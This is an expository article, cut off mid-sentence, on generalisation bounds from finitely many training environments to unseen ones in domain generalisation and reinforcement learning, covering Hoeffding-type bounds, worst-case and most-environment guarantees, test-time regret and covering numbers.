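# Generalisation from a finite set of training environments to unseen ones, and the role of polynomial metric-entropy assumptions

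## Environments, distributions over them, and three kinds of shift

Standard learning theory assumes that training and test examples come from the same probability distribution. But real data comes from particular environments, such as hospitals, cameras, countries or simulated worlds, and people often want a predictor to work in an environment that supplied none of the training data. Researchers call this problem domain generalisation, or zero-shot generalisation in reinforcement learning, where the learner chooses actions instead of labels. The theoretical question is how much good performance in a finite number of training environments implies about performance in a new one.

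*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets in which training and test data come from different sources, or from the same sources in different proportions. One dataset contains 455,954 small image patches from microscope slides of lymph nodes, and the task is to predict whether a patch contains breast-cancer tissue. The slides come from five hospitals. Predictors trained on patches from three of the hospitals correctly classified 93.2% of new patches from those three, but only 70.3% of patches from a hospital not used in training. Hospitals differ in their patients, their scanners and the way they stain tissue, and staining is probably the main factor here.

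### Two levels of sampling

An environment is one source of data, or one decision problem, with its own probability law. Each hospital in the tumour task is an environment. Papers also use the terms domain, task or level. The usual model has two stages of sampling. First, n environments e_1, …, e_n are drawn independently from the environment distribution P, a probability distribution over all the environments that might turn up. Then each of these environments yields m independent observations from its own law. In the tumour task, n is 3 and m is about 100,000, since *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) describes a training set of 302,436 patches. This m overstates the number of independent observations, because the patches come from only ten slides per hospital and patches from the same slide have a lot in common.

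Let the loss of a predictor f on one observation lie between 0 and 1, for instance 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

- L_e(f) is the expected loss of f on a fresh observation from environment e, such as its error rate in one hospital.
- L_train(f) is the average training loss, (1/n) Σ Z_i(f), where Z_i(f) is the average loss of f over the m observations from e_i.
- L_P(f) = E_{e∼P}[L_e(f)] is the expected loss in a new environment from P.

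The generalisation gap is the difference between L_P(f) and L_train(f). The learner can compute L_train(f), and L_P(f) is what its users care about.

For a predictor that someone chose before seeing the data, L_train(f) is an unbiased estimate of L_P(f), and its variance splits in two:

Var L_train(f) = τ²/n + σ²/(nm)

Here τ² is the variance of L_e(f) from one environment to another, and σ² is the average variance of the loss within an environment. More observations per hospital shrink only the σ² term. Suppose the error rate of f varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, and five hospitals supply a million patches between them. Sampling patches then contributes at most 0.05 points of standard error. Sampling hospitals contributes 4.5 points, because the five hospitals are only five draws from the distribution over environments. Fifteen more hospitals would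 halve this figure, but another million patches from the same five would not change it.

Medical data is often this lopsided. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) uses ten million observations from 400,000 patients, but only nine databases. Whether n is nine is partly a matter of judgement. One database pools 207 American hospitals and another pools twelve around Chicago, so counting hospitals gives a much larger n. But 207 hospitals in one country are hardly independent draws from a P that also generates hospitals in Amsterdam, Salzburg and Zhejiang, and a calculation that treats them as independent will be too optimistic.

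In reinforcement learning, the environment is a decision problem, such as a level of a video game. A policy π maps situations to actions, an episode is one run through the environment, and the value V_e(π) is the average total reward π collects in an episode of e. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) formalises this as a contextual Markov decision process, which is a family of decision problems indexed by a context, such as a random seed or a vector of physical parameters, that stays constant within an episode. The counterpart of L_P(f) is V_P(π) = E_{e∼P}[V_e(π)]. If we rescale rewards so that values lie between 0 and 1, we can use 1 − V_e(π) as the loss, and the arithmetic above still applies.

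The standard protocol for Procgen, a suite of games with computer-generated levels, is to train for 25 million steps on 200 levels and then test on the full range of levels. Each level counts as one environment, so the sample of environments has size 200. The survey also warns that a small gap between training and test performance can be misleading, because a policy that acts at random does equally badly on training levels and new ones and so has a gap of about zero.

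### Three relations between the test environment and P

The hospital that receives the finished predictor may be drawn from P independently, just as the training hospitals were. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) uses this set-up for reinforcement learning, with separate training and test contexts from one distribution. Two WILDS tasks come close to it. One is recognising animals in photographs from 323 wildlife cameras, and the other is completing code from 8,421 software repositories. Koh and colleagues divided the cameras and repositories between training and test at random. Performance still fell, from 47.0 to 31.0 in macro F1 (which gives rare species equal weight) on the animal task and from 75.4% to 67.9% in accuracy on the code task.

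Alternatively, the test hospital may come from a different distribution Q over the same environments. A health service might train on whichever hospitals volunteered, mostly large ones, and then install the predictor mainly in small rural ones, which P rarely produces. In the simplest version, which Koh and colleagues call subpopulation shift, every test environment appeared in training and only the proportions change. In their task of spotting toxic online comments, accuracy was 92.2% on average but 56.0% on the worst-served demographic group, so accuracy would be far below the average on a test population made up mostly of that group.

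The new environment may also be one that P could never produce. Londschien and colleagues set apart three of their nine databases as "truly out-of-distribution", including one from a children's hospital. If P generates only general adult intensive-care units, a paediatric unit has probability zero under P, so drawing more environments from P will not produce one. A robot policy trained in simulation often faces this kind of shift when it has to act in the physical world.

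It is not always easy to tell whether an environment falls inside or outside Q. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) defines one distribution over contexts such as gravity and friction for training and another for evaluation. Whether the evaluation values fall inside Q depends on whether the training distribution gives them any weight.

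The distribution of observations shifts in all these cases. Even when the test hospital is a new draw from P, its patches follow a different law from the training patches, given the training hospitals already drawn. But the training and test environments are then independent and identically distributed, so swapping the new hospital with any training hospital would not change the probabilities. This symmetry no longer holds when the test environment is drawn from a different distribution Q or comes from outside P altogether. A guarantee then needs either an extra term for the distance between training and test environments, which a later section covers, or an assumption about what they share.

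The drop in the tumour task, from 93.2% to 70.3%, probably overstates the loss at a typical new hospital, because the test hospital was not chosen at random. *Learning domain-agnostic visual representation for computational pathology using medically-irrelevant style transfer augmentation* (2021) reports that WILDS uses this hospital for testing because its patches were the most visually distinctive of the five. The two figures also come from different hospitals, so some of the drop may only mean that the test hospital's slides are harder to read. Koh and colleagues themselves discuss this weakness of such comparisons.

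### A bound for finitely many predictors

A guarantee for a new draw from P can be proved in a few lines. Suppose the learner chooses among M predictors that were fixed before any data was seen, with losses between 0 and 1.

Take one predictor f from the list. The numbers Z_1(f), …, Z_n(f) are independent, because the environments are, and all lie in [0,1]. Each has mean L_P(f), since averaging over both the choice of environment and the observations within it gives the expected loss in a new environment. Hoeffding's inequality, a 1963 result about averages of bounded independent quantities, then gives

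Pr( |L_train(f) − L_P(f)| > t ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

That is not yet enough, because the learner picks its predictor after looking at the data and will tend to pick one whose training loss came out luckily low. The bound has to hold for the whole list at once, a property known as uniform convergence. The probability that at least one of M predictors misbehaves is at most the sum of their separate probabilities (the union bound), so it is at most 2M exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor on the list satisfies

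|L_train(f) − L_P(f)| ≤ sqrt( log(2M/δ) / (2n) )

The bound does not depend on m, the number of observations per environment. It is the same whether each hospital contributes one patch or a million, although the variance formula shows that the actual error falls slightly as m grows.

With a thousand predictors and δ = 0.05, five hospitals give a bound of 1.03, which is uninformative because a loss cannot exceed 1. Two hundred game levels give 0.16, and the roughly 5,300 training repositories in the code-completion task give 0.03. Bringing the bound below 0.05 takes 2,120 environments. With a million predictors, this rises only to 3,501, because the bound depends on M only through its logarithm. These figures allow for the least favourable P, and the true gap will be much smaller where environments barely differ. But a learner with five hospitals has little evidence about how much hospitals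 differ.

A neural network with real-valued weights belongs to an infinite class, so M is infinite and the bound is useless. Covering numbers, which count how many predictors suffice to approximate all the others, will replace M.

### Origins of the set-up

Vapnik, Valiant, Blumer and others worked out uniform bounds of this type in the 1970s and 1980s for a single distribution, where n is the number of observations. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) extended the argument to tasks drawn from a distribution over tasks. *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2017) is among the later papers that credit Baxter with the two-stage sampling model. The vocabulary can mislead, since Baxter calls a single source of data a task and reserves "environment" for the distribution over tasks.

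Baxter's learner chooses a space of predictors, for example a set of neural-network features, and then fits a new predictor within that space to each task. The resulting bound needs both n and m to be large, because the predictor that best fits a small sample looks better than it is, and adding more tasks with equally small samples does not remove that bias. A single predictor used unchanged in every hospital avoids this problem, which is why m could drop out of the bound above. For neural-network features, Baxter shows that it is enough to have on the order of a + b/n examples per task, where a is roughly the number a task would need if the right features were already known and b measures the complexity of the candidate feature sets. Adding tasks therefore reduces the number of examples needed from each, but not below the order of a.

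Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, states a law of the same shape for a single predictor across environments that each have their own best classifier. The proof wrongly assumes that one predictor fitted to all the environments has an average training loss no higher than separate predictors fitted to each, when the inequality runs the other way. Two hospitals that give opposite labels to the same patches are a counterexample, because no single predictor can do well in both, however many patches they supply. A separate step in Zheng's argument is valid and applies to environments outside P. Without a common P, the bound on test loss gains a term for the distance between the training and test distributions, and more training data from the same environments does not shrink that term.

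Some learners need an accurate loss estimate in each training environment. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) handles this by dividing the permitted probability of failure among the environments. Under the usual single-distribution bounds, the number of observations needed per environment then grows only with the logarithm of n.

Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2011) introduced the version of the problem in which one predictor must serve a new environment without any labels from it, in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*. Their environments were patients. A blood sample yields measurements on tens of thousands of cells, a specialist has to mark which cells are lymphocytes, and the distribution of measurements differs from patient to patient. They trained on ten patients and tested on 25. Their method, which adjusts to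 the new patient's unlabelled cells, misclassified 2.29% of cells, a slight improvement on the 2.32% from pooling the training data. Their more lasting contribution was an error bound with a term of order 1/√n, where n is the number of patients, which more cells per patient cannot reduce. According to the survey *Domain Generalization* by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), the name "domain generalization" came two years later, in *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* by Muandet and colleagues (2013).

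Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, extended the analysis of this setting from finite classes of predictors to infinite ones. They cite a 2021 paper by Ahuja and colleagues as the precedent for finite classes. Their bound has separate sampling-error terms for the observations, of order 1/√(mn), and for the environments, of order 1/√n. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, study the number of environments needed as a quantity in its own right, which they call domain sample complexity.

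## What a finite set of environments can guarantee: the average, most environments, or the worst case

The bound for finitely many predictors controls L_P(f), the expected loss in a new environment. But a hospital that installs a predictor mostly cares about the error rate on its own patients, which can be high even when L_P(f) is low. Training on n environments supports some stronger guarantees much better than others.

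### Four kinds of guarantee

Let F be the class of predictors that the learner can choose from, and let ε be a small tolerance.

- An average-case guarantee bounds the expected loss over a fresh draw from P. It usually has the form L_P(f) ≤ min_g L_P(g) + ε, where g ranges over F, so that f is nearly as good on average as the best single predictor.
- A most-environments guarantee bounds the loss in all but a small fraction γ of environments, weighted by P. If τ is the highest acceptable loss, it has the form Pr_{e∼P}[L_e(f) > τ] ≤ γ.
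- A worst-case guarantee has the form L_e(f) ≤ τ for every environment e in a stated set.
- An instance-optimal guarantee compares f with the best predictor for the particular environment met at test time: L_e(f) ≤ min_g L_e(g) + ε.

*On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses a slightly weaker form of instance-optimality, in which the shortfall L_e(f) − min_g L_e(g) only has to be at most ε on average over P. This is still much more demanding than an average-case guarantee, because f is compared with the best predictor for each environment instead of with the single predictor that does best on average.

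An example from Dwork and colleagues shows how these guarantees differ. Predictor A has an error rate of 0.3 in every environment, while predictor B has an error rate of 0 in half of the environments and 0.5 in the other half.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Average error rate | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Fraction of environments with an error rate above 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Worst error rate | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Average shortfall from the better of the two in each environment | 0.15 | 0.10 |

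B is better on average, but A is better if the aim is a tolerable error rate in most environments or in all of them. Neither is instance-optimal, since each is the better choice in half of the environments.

Standard training pools the data from all environments and picks the predictor with the fewest errors overall, so it tends to pick B. This becomes more likely with more environments, and with 100 training environments the probability that B looks better is about 97%. A company that pays a fixed cost per error should prefer B, but a health service that owes every hospital a tolerable error rate should prefer A.

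The choice of guarantee matters less when losses are close to zero. Markov's inequality bounds the fraction of environments with loss above τ by L_P(f)/τ, where L_P(f) is the average loss. An average loss of 0.003 therefore leaves at most 1% of environments above 0.3, while an average of 0.25 could leave as many as 83% above it. Dwork and colleagues point out that an average of 0.25 could also come from a predictor that is perfect in three quarters of the environments and wrong about everything in the rest. A guarantee that the loss is at most τ in all but a fraction γ of environments implies that L_P(f) ≤ τ + γ, because no loss exceeds 1.

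Pooling data across environments can fail even when only average performance matters. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that have only a record of actions someone else chose. Its example has two equally likely environments and three actions. The upper and lower actions each give a reward of 1 in one environment and -1 in the other, so their average reward is 0. The middle action gives 0 in one environment and 1 in the other, so its average reward is 0.5. But whoever collected the data mostly acted well, so the record contains the upper and lower actions only where they gave 1, and the middle action only where it gave 0. A learner that pools the record without environment labels will therefore avoid the middle action, even though it is the best on average. Wang and colleagues prove that pooled data of this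 kind are indistinguishable from data from a single averaged environment.

### Why nobody can promise the best policy for each environment

The argument against promising instance-optimality has four premises.

1. The learner's data come from n environments drawn from P.
2. The learner fixes one policy before it has any evidence about the test environment.
3. Environments can disagree about the right action in situations that look the same.
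4. Rare environments may leave no trace in the training data. For example, 100 draws miss an environment of mass 1% with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37.

A fixed policy and disagreement between environments are enough to rule out instance-optimality, however good the data. Ye and colleagues show this in their Proposition 3.2 with a very simple family of M environments. Each has one situation, one time step and the same M actions. In environment i, action i pays 1 and every other action pays 0, so the best policy for environment i has value 1. Now take any policy at all, and let q_i be the probability that it chooses action i. If environment i has probability p_i under P, the expected value of the policy is

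Σ p_i q_i ≤ max_i p_i

so it falls short of the best policy for each environment by at least 1 − max_i p_i on average. With two equally likely environments the shortfall is at least 0.5, and with ten it is at least 0.9. The calculation never mentions training data. Even a learner that knew P exactly would face the same shortfall.

The shortfall depends on P, however. If one environment has probability 0.99, the bound is only 0.01. So the proposition shows that instance-optimality can fail badly, but not that it's likely to for any particular collection of hospitals or game levels. Wang and colleagues argue that the impossibility also applies to learning from recorded data, because this is harder than learning by interaction, and they aim for an average-case guarantee instead. Ye and colleagues also aim for an average-case guarantee when the agent cannot learn at test time, and their theorem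 is based on the covering number of the policy class.

The construction also relies on the environments looking identical. If each hospital's slides had a recognisable colour, a single predictor could use the colour to read each slide in the way appropriate to its hospital, and disagreement would no longer be an obstacle. But the learner would still need to find out how to read slides of each colour. If there are 100 equally likely hospitals, 100 draws will miss about 37 of them, and without further assumptions the data contain no information about how to read slides from those 37. It takes 299 draws to have a 95% chance of including one particular hospital. Average loss is a poor way to detect these failures, since total failure in a hospital of mass 1% raises L_P(f) by only 0.01.

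Structure shared by all environments can fill such gaps, but similarity between environments does not always make learning easy. In *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) consider families of environments with very similar rewards and dynamics, where one policy is near-optimal in all of them. They prove that finding a policy that generalises can still take an infeasible number of queries in the worst case, even if sampling environments is free and each environment is easy to solve separately. This obstacle differs from that of Ye and colleagues because a good common policy exists and the difficulty lies in finding it.

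### Bounding the fraction of bad environments

A weaker requirement is that the predictor be acceptable in nearly all environments, even if it is the best in none of them. Dwork and colleagues assume only that a single predictor in the class has a tolerable error rate in every environment that P produces; the best predictor may differ between environments. The opposed-actions family above has no such policy when M is large, because choosing at random has a loss of (M − 1)/M in every environment, and no policy has a smaller worst-case loss.

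Their learner uses min-max training, which picks the predictor whose highest error rate across the training environments is lowest. In the example with A and B, it picks A if the sample contains at least one environment where B does badly. The probability that five draws all miss those environments is 1/32, or about 3%.

The guarantee is easiest to see with M predictors fixed in advance, when the error rates in the training environments are known exactly. Suppose a predictor has an error rate above τ in more than a fraction γ of environments. The probability that none of these turns up in n draws is at most (1 − γ)^n, which is at most exp(−γn). The union bound then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, any of the M predictors that is acceptable in all n training environments is unacceptable in at most a fraction

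γ = log(M/δ) / n

of environments. With a thousand predictors and δ = 0.05, 200 game levels give γ = 0.05. The bound shrinks like 1/n, which is faster than the 1/√n of the earlier bound on the generalisation gap, because the chosen predictor had no failures at all in training. Five hospitals are still far too few. Even for a single predictor fixed in advance, success in five out of five hospitals is compatible, at 95% confidence, with failure in 45% of all hospitals.

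For infinite classes, Dwork and colleagues replace log M with the domain shattering dimension. Given the threshold τ and a margin α, the class shatters a set S of environments if, for every subset E of S, some predictor in the class has an error rate below τ − α in every environment in E and above τ in every other environment in S. The domain shattering dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. A large d means that predictors in the class fail in many different combinations of environments. The dimension is 0 if every predictor is acceptable everywhere, and at most 1 if there is only one environment. An older measure, the fat-shattering dimension, allows a different threshold for each environment, so it can be large even when every predictor is acceptable everywhere. Dwork and colleagues keep the threshold fixed to avoid this.

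Their main theorem assumes that the learner knows every predictor's error rate in each training environment to within ε, and that some predictor has an error rate of at most τ − α − 2ε in every environment. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the predictor from min-max training has an error rate above τ in at most a fraction

O( (d log² n + log(1/δ)) / n )

of environments. The proof follows the same lines as the finite case. The tolerable predictor has an error rate of at most τ − α − 2ε in the training environments, so min-max training must find one with at most τ − α there, after allowing for estimation errors. Dwork and colleagues then give each predictor a label on each environment: 1 if its error rate is above τ, 0 if it is below τ − α, and undefined in between. A combinatorial lemma shows that, on n environments, about n^(d log n) patterns of zeros and ones are enough to represent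 the whole class. The logarithm of this number takes the place of log M, which is where d log² n comes from.

The constant hidden in the O is probably not small, but even a constant of 1 gives modest results. With d = 8 and δ = 0.05, 200 game levels give about 1.1, which is uninformative, and 5,300 code repositories give 0.11. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that d is not easy to determine for a given class and collection of environments, but the learner can run the algorithm without knowing d, τ or α. A looser threshold, with the margin widened to match, gives a smaller d, so the same predictor has a series of guarantees in which higher error rates affect fewer environments.

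A lower bound shows that the dependence on d and n is close to the best possible. For thresholds somewhat stricter than τ, no algorithm can guarantee a fraction of bad environments smaller than the order of (d + log(1/δ))/n. With τ = 0.3 and α = 0.1, the lower bound applies to thresholds below 0.222. The bound requires a source of data on which every predictor in the class is perfect, which exists whenever all the predictors agree on at least one input. Dwork and colleagues also have to add a few environments to the family, some built by flipping the labels in existing ones. Without this addition, the lower bound can be false. For example, if the environments have no inputs in common, one predictor may be the best in all of them, and a learner that knows the family can choose it without seeing any training data, however large d is.

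The proof relies on rare environments. It puts most of the probability on the uninformative source of data and spreads the rest over d informative environments, each with labels that may be flipped. When n is small compared with d/γ, the training sample misses most of these environments, and the learner can only guess whether the labels in the missing ones are flipped.

Dwork and colleagues also show that d = O(v log(1/α)) for any collection of environments, where v is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Suppose the class shatters k environments. Then it contains 2^k predictors, any two of which differ in error rate by more than α in at least one environment. Replacing each environment with a sample of order k/α² points preserves these differences, so no two of the 2^k predictors label the combined k²/α² points identically.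 A class of VC dimension v can label N points in at most (eN/v)^v ways, and solving for k gives the bound, which some classes attain up to a constant. So any class that is learnable in the ordinary sense from a single distribution also has a most-environments guarantee, although the number of environments needed may be large. If the environments are alike, far fewer may be needed than v suggests, and a later section makes this precise using covers of the environment space.

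*Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* also aims to bound the fraction of environments where the loss is too high, but it counts an environment as bad as soon as its loss reaches the threshold, with no margin α. Without the margin, the corresponding dimension is infinite for linear predictors with more than one input feature, unless one restricts the environments. The two results are compatible, since v log(1/α) also grows without limit as α goes to zero. The dimension is finite if, for example, the features within each class are normally distributed with a covariance that is the same in every environment up to a scale factor.

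The same work suggests handling disagreement between environments by letting the predictor return a set of labels. If hospitals disagree about a patch, the predictor can return both labels and be right in all of them. Larger sets are less informative, and a predictor that always returned every label would never be wrong, so the aim is to keep the sets as small as possible while missing each true label only rarely.

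None of these bounds covers every environment. If a health service has 1,000 equally weighted hospitals and γ is 0.05, the guarantee allows 50 of them to have any error rate and does not identify them. They might well have something in common, such as treating children. More training environments will reduce γ but cannot bring it to zero. An environment of mass 1/n is missing from n draws with probability about 0.37, whether n is 100 or a million.

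### Guarantees for every environment in a stated set

A most-environments guarantee becomes a worst-case guarantee if P has finitely many environments and γ is smaller than the probability of the rarest. With 100 equally likely environments, γ must be below 0.01, and the bound for a thousand predictors falls below this after 991 draws. This helps little when there are many environments or some are very rare.

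Another option is to guarantee good performance only in the k environments that supplied data, and not in unseen ones. *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) shows that about (v + k)/ε² observations in total are enough to come within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case error rate, up to factors that grow more slowly than any power of k/ε. Measuring every predictor's error rate separately in each environment would take about vk/ε². For v = 100, five hospitals and ε = 0.05, these totals are roughly 42,000 and 200,000 observations. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (2023) improves the result to within logarithmic factors of a lower bound. It also shows that the learner needs far more observations if it has to output a single deterministic predictor from the original class.

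In simulation, the learner may be able to generate any environment in the stated set and search for those where its policy does worst. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study this approach in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, for agents that might learn the wrong goal. In one of their tasks, a mouse has to find cheese in a maze. The cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner during training, so going to the corner works almost as well as going to the cheese.

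They prove that if the levels that distinguish the two goals have total probability at most ε in training, a policy can be within ε of the best average return and still pursue the wrong goal in every level. Minimising the largest regret gives a stronger guarantee, where regret is the shortfall from the best achievable return in a level. If a policy's largest regret over all levels is within ε of the minimum, its average return is within ε of the best under any distribution over those levels. This does not contradict the proposition of Ye and colleagues, because the policy in this theorem can observe which level it is in, so some policy is optimal in every level. If the policy cannot observe the level, the bound worsens by the smallest value of the largest regret that a fixed policy can achieve.

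Using regret instead of loss as the target matters. Suppose one hospital's slides are so blurred that every predictor has an error rate of 0.45 there. A predictor with an error rate of 0.1 at all other hospitals then has the same highest loss as one with 0.45 everywhere, so minimising the highest loss does not favour the better predictor. Similarly, Abdel Sadek and colleagues find that maximising the lowest return can lead to the wrong goal if some levels offer little return to any policy.

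In the experiments, ordinary training on random levels produced agents that pursued the wrong goal in two of three tasks until about 10% of training levels distinguished it from the intended goal. In the third task, 1% was enough. Methods that search for high-regret levels did better in most cases, and all of them learned to go to the cheese when 1% of levels had it away from the corner. The most advanced version succeeded in all three tasks at every positive percentage tested, down to 0.001%, but it was given the exact best return for each level. When the same method had to estimate that return from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in the most complex task. When the training distribution contained no distinguishing levels, success depended on whether the method could create them by editing other levels. The guarantee therefore depends on being able to reach every environment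 in the stated set, which is feasible for mazes but much harder for hospitals.

### Learning after deployment

The policy also need not be fixed before the agent sees the test environment. If the agent spends K episodes there and can change its policy after each one, a natural measure of performance is regret, the total shortfall over these episodes from the best policy for that environment. An agent whose regret grows more slowly than K approaches instance-optimality in the long run.

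Ye and colleagues propose a two-stage method. During training, it collects a small set of policies that includes a near-optimal one for nearly every environment, and records the value each policy should achieve. After deployment, it tries the policy with the highest recorded value. If the rewards differ from that value by more than chance would explain, it discards the policy and tries the next one. The expected regret is of order √(C(P)·K), up to a logarithmic factor, where C(P) is the smallest number of environments whose total probability exceeds 1 − 1/√K. A matching lower bound shows that any method has regret of at least this order for some distributions P, regardless of the amount of training.

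With 100 equally likely environments and 10,000 episodes, C(P) is 100 and the regret is of order 1,000, or 0.1 per episode. After a million episodes it is 0.01 per episode. These figures leave out constants and the logarithmic factor, which would multiply the first by about 9 and the second by about 14. Without any training, the usual bound replaces C(P) with the number of situations times the number of actions times the length of an episode, which is often far larger than 100. But the training stage needs on the order of C(P)·K sampled environments, or about a million for 10,000 episodes in this example.

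Even perfect knowledge of P may help little in the long run. Ye and colleagues construct a family of environments with a single situation, in which the average payoff of each action can be anything between 0 and 1. They compare an agent that knows P exactly with one that knows nothing about P and follows a standard rule for balancing exploration and exploitation. As K goes to infinity, knowing P reduces regret by at most a factor of 16, for every P with a continuous density that is positive everywhere. This is because knowledge of P is a fixed amount of information, while the evidence from the test environment keeps growing. Knowing P can still be very useful in the first few episodes, and the result does not cover families with a few clearly different environments.

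Mutti and Tamar (2024), in *Test-Time Regret Minimization in Meta Reinforcement Learning*, study worst-case rather than average regret over such finite families, assuming that training has revealed all M environments perfectly. In general, regret still grows like √K. It grows only like log K if, for any two environments, the agent can reach a situation where some action tells them apart. The agent can then compare candidates in pairs until one remains, and use the best policy for it. The known upper bound for this method grows like M², and Mutti and Tamar prove that at least a factor of M is unavoidable under this assumption alone.

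Identification can be much faster if the family has more structure. If each test rules out a fixed share of the remaining candidates, the number of tests grows like log M, so a thousand environments might take about ten tests instead of a thousand. Mutti and Tamar also give the example of an agent exploring unknown terrain in the dark. The agent can light a torch before choosing a direction, and this single action reveals which environment it is in.

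In all these results, the agent's mistakes in the test environment have real consequences. A recommender system can make some bad suggestions without serious harm, but a hospital may not be able to tolerate a series of bad treatment policies while the system identifies which environment it is in. Ye and colleagues suggest that when large regret is intolerable, it is better to find a training environment close to the target than to train on a diverse set and hope for generalisation.

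### Hidden uncertainty from finitely many training environments

A policy fixed before deployment can still adapt somewhat if it has memory and an episode lasts more than one step. In the opposed-actions family, an agent with several attempts could try the actions in turn until one worked. The one-step construction rules this out because the agent must act before it has any evidence.

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argue that this kind of adaptation is useful much more often than one would expect. Their example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a new zoo. It can look through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are. Reading the map is better in the training zoos, because the robot can learn those maps perfectly. But if it would misread more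 than 5% of new maps, looking through the windows is better in a new zoo, even though it was worse in every training zoo.

The map contains all the information the robot needs, but many ways of reading maps fit the training zoos and give different results on new maps. Limited data can therefore bring back the conflict between environments even when the agent can fully observe each one.

Ghosh and colleagues formalise this as the epistemic POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observed Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see everything that matters. Each episode of the epistemic POMDP begins by drawing a complete set of rules for the world from the posterior distribution, which weights each possible set by how plausible it is after training. The agent then acts under those rules without knowing what they are. If the prior distribution is correct, a policy's expected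 return in this problem equals its expected return at test time. This is still an average-case guarantee, but it averages over the learner's uncertainty as well as over environments.

The best policy in a POMDP generally depends on what has happened so far in the episode, and the best policy without memory may have to act at random. Ghosh and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which an agent guesses the label of an image until it is right, and tries to make as few wrong guesses as possible. Suppose the agent thinks an image is 80% likely to show a T-shirt and 20% likely to show a coat, and has at most 20 guesses. If it always gives the most likely answer, it will guess "T-shirt" 20 times when the image shows a coat, and so make 4 wrong guesses on average. Switching to "coat" after the first failure reduces the average to 0.2. An agent without memory does best by choosing labels with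 probabilities proportional to the square roots of its beliefs. It then guesses "T-shirt" two thirds of the time and makes about 0.8 wrong guesses on average. Standard reinforcement learning tends to find the policy that averages 4 wrong guesses, since all three do equally well on training images whose labels the agent has learned.

*Why generalization in RL is difficult* (Ghosh, 2021), a shorter account for general readers, describes the same failure in mazes. An agent that wrongly tries to walk through a wall in a new maze will keep trying, because its policy always gives the same action in the same situation. Adding randomness everywhere does not reliably fix this, because the right amount depends on how uncertain the agent should be in each situation. Ghosh and colleagues prove that generic methods of adding randomness can do arbitrarily badly.

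Computing the posterior distribution is infeasible for most realistic problems, so the LEEP method uses a rough approximation. It trains four policies on different random resamples of the training levels, penalises them for disagreeing, and combines them, keeping any action that at least one of them favours. With 200 training levels per game, LEEP achieved higher test returns than a standard algorithm on three of four Procgen games and matched it on the fourth. With only 50 levels of the maze game, the standard algorithm got worse on new levels during training and ended up below its untrained starting point, while LEEP avoided this decline.

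## Covering numbers and the two things called polynomial metric entropy

Most predictors in an infinite class are nearly identical to others in the class. If a finite list contains a close match for every predictor in the class, the list's length can replace M in the bounds for M fixed predictors, which adds a small approximation error.

### Covers and packings

Given a distance between predictors, an ε-cover of a class is a subset such that every predictor in the class lies within ε of at least one predictor in the subset. The covering number N(ε) is the size of the smallest ε-cover, or infinity if no finite one exists. Its natural logarithm, log N(ε), is the metric entropy of the class. An ε-packing is a subset whose predictors are all more than ε apart, and the packing number Pack(ε) is the size of the largest one.

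Suppose a blood test produces a number x, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and a predictor classifies the patient as ill if x is at least some threshold t. The predictors with thresholds s and t disagree on a fraction |s − t| of patients, which can serve as the distance between them. The thresholds 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, …, 0.99 form a 0.01-cover with 50 members. No smaller cover exists, because each member covers an interval of length at most 0.02. In general, N(ε) is 1/(2ε), rounded up.

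Packings are useful because they bound covering numbers from both sides:

Pack(2ε) ≤ N(ε) ≤ Pack(ε)

The right-hand inequality holds because a packing of maximal size is also a cover. If some predictor were more than ε from every member, we could add it to the packing. The left-hand inequality holds because no member of an ε-cover can be within ε of two predictors that are more than 2ε apart. For thresholds at ε = 0.01, the three numbers are 50, 50 and 100.

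With several parameters, covering becomes a question about volume. Sutherland (2024), in *PAC Learning; Infinite H*, gives the standard argument for a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. Take a largest ε-packing and draw a ball of radius ε/2 around each of its points. These small balls do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + ε/2. Volume scales as the d-th power of the radius, so there are at most ((1 + ε/2)/(ε/2))^d = (1 + 2/ε)^d of them. For ε ≤ 1 this gives

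(1/ε)^d ≤ N(ε) ≤ (3/ε)^d

where the lower bound holds because the balls of a cover must have at least the volume of the whole. In ten dimensions with ε = 0.1, a cover needs between 10^10 and about 6 × 10^14 points. The metric entropy is only between 23 and 34.

If similar parameters produce similar predictions, a cover of the parameters also gives a cover of the predictors. Sutherland's example is the linear predictor w·x, where the d-dimensional weight vector w has length at most B and the input x has length at most C. Changing the weights from w to v changes the prediction by at most C times the distance between w and v. An (ε/C)-cover of the weights therefore gives an ε-cover of the predictors, and N(ε) ≤ (3BC/ε)^d for ε up to BC.

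### Two assumptions with one name

The bound for linear predictors is an instance of polynomial covering numbers, the assumption that

N(ε) ≤ (A/ε)^p, or equivalently log N(ε) ≤ p log(A/ε)

for some constants A and p and all ε between 0 and 1. A much weaker assumption, polynomial entropy, places the power on the logarithm:

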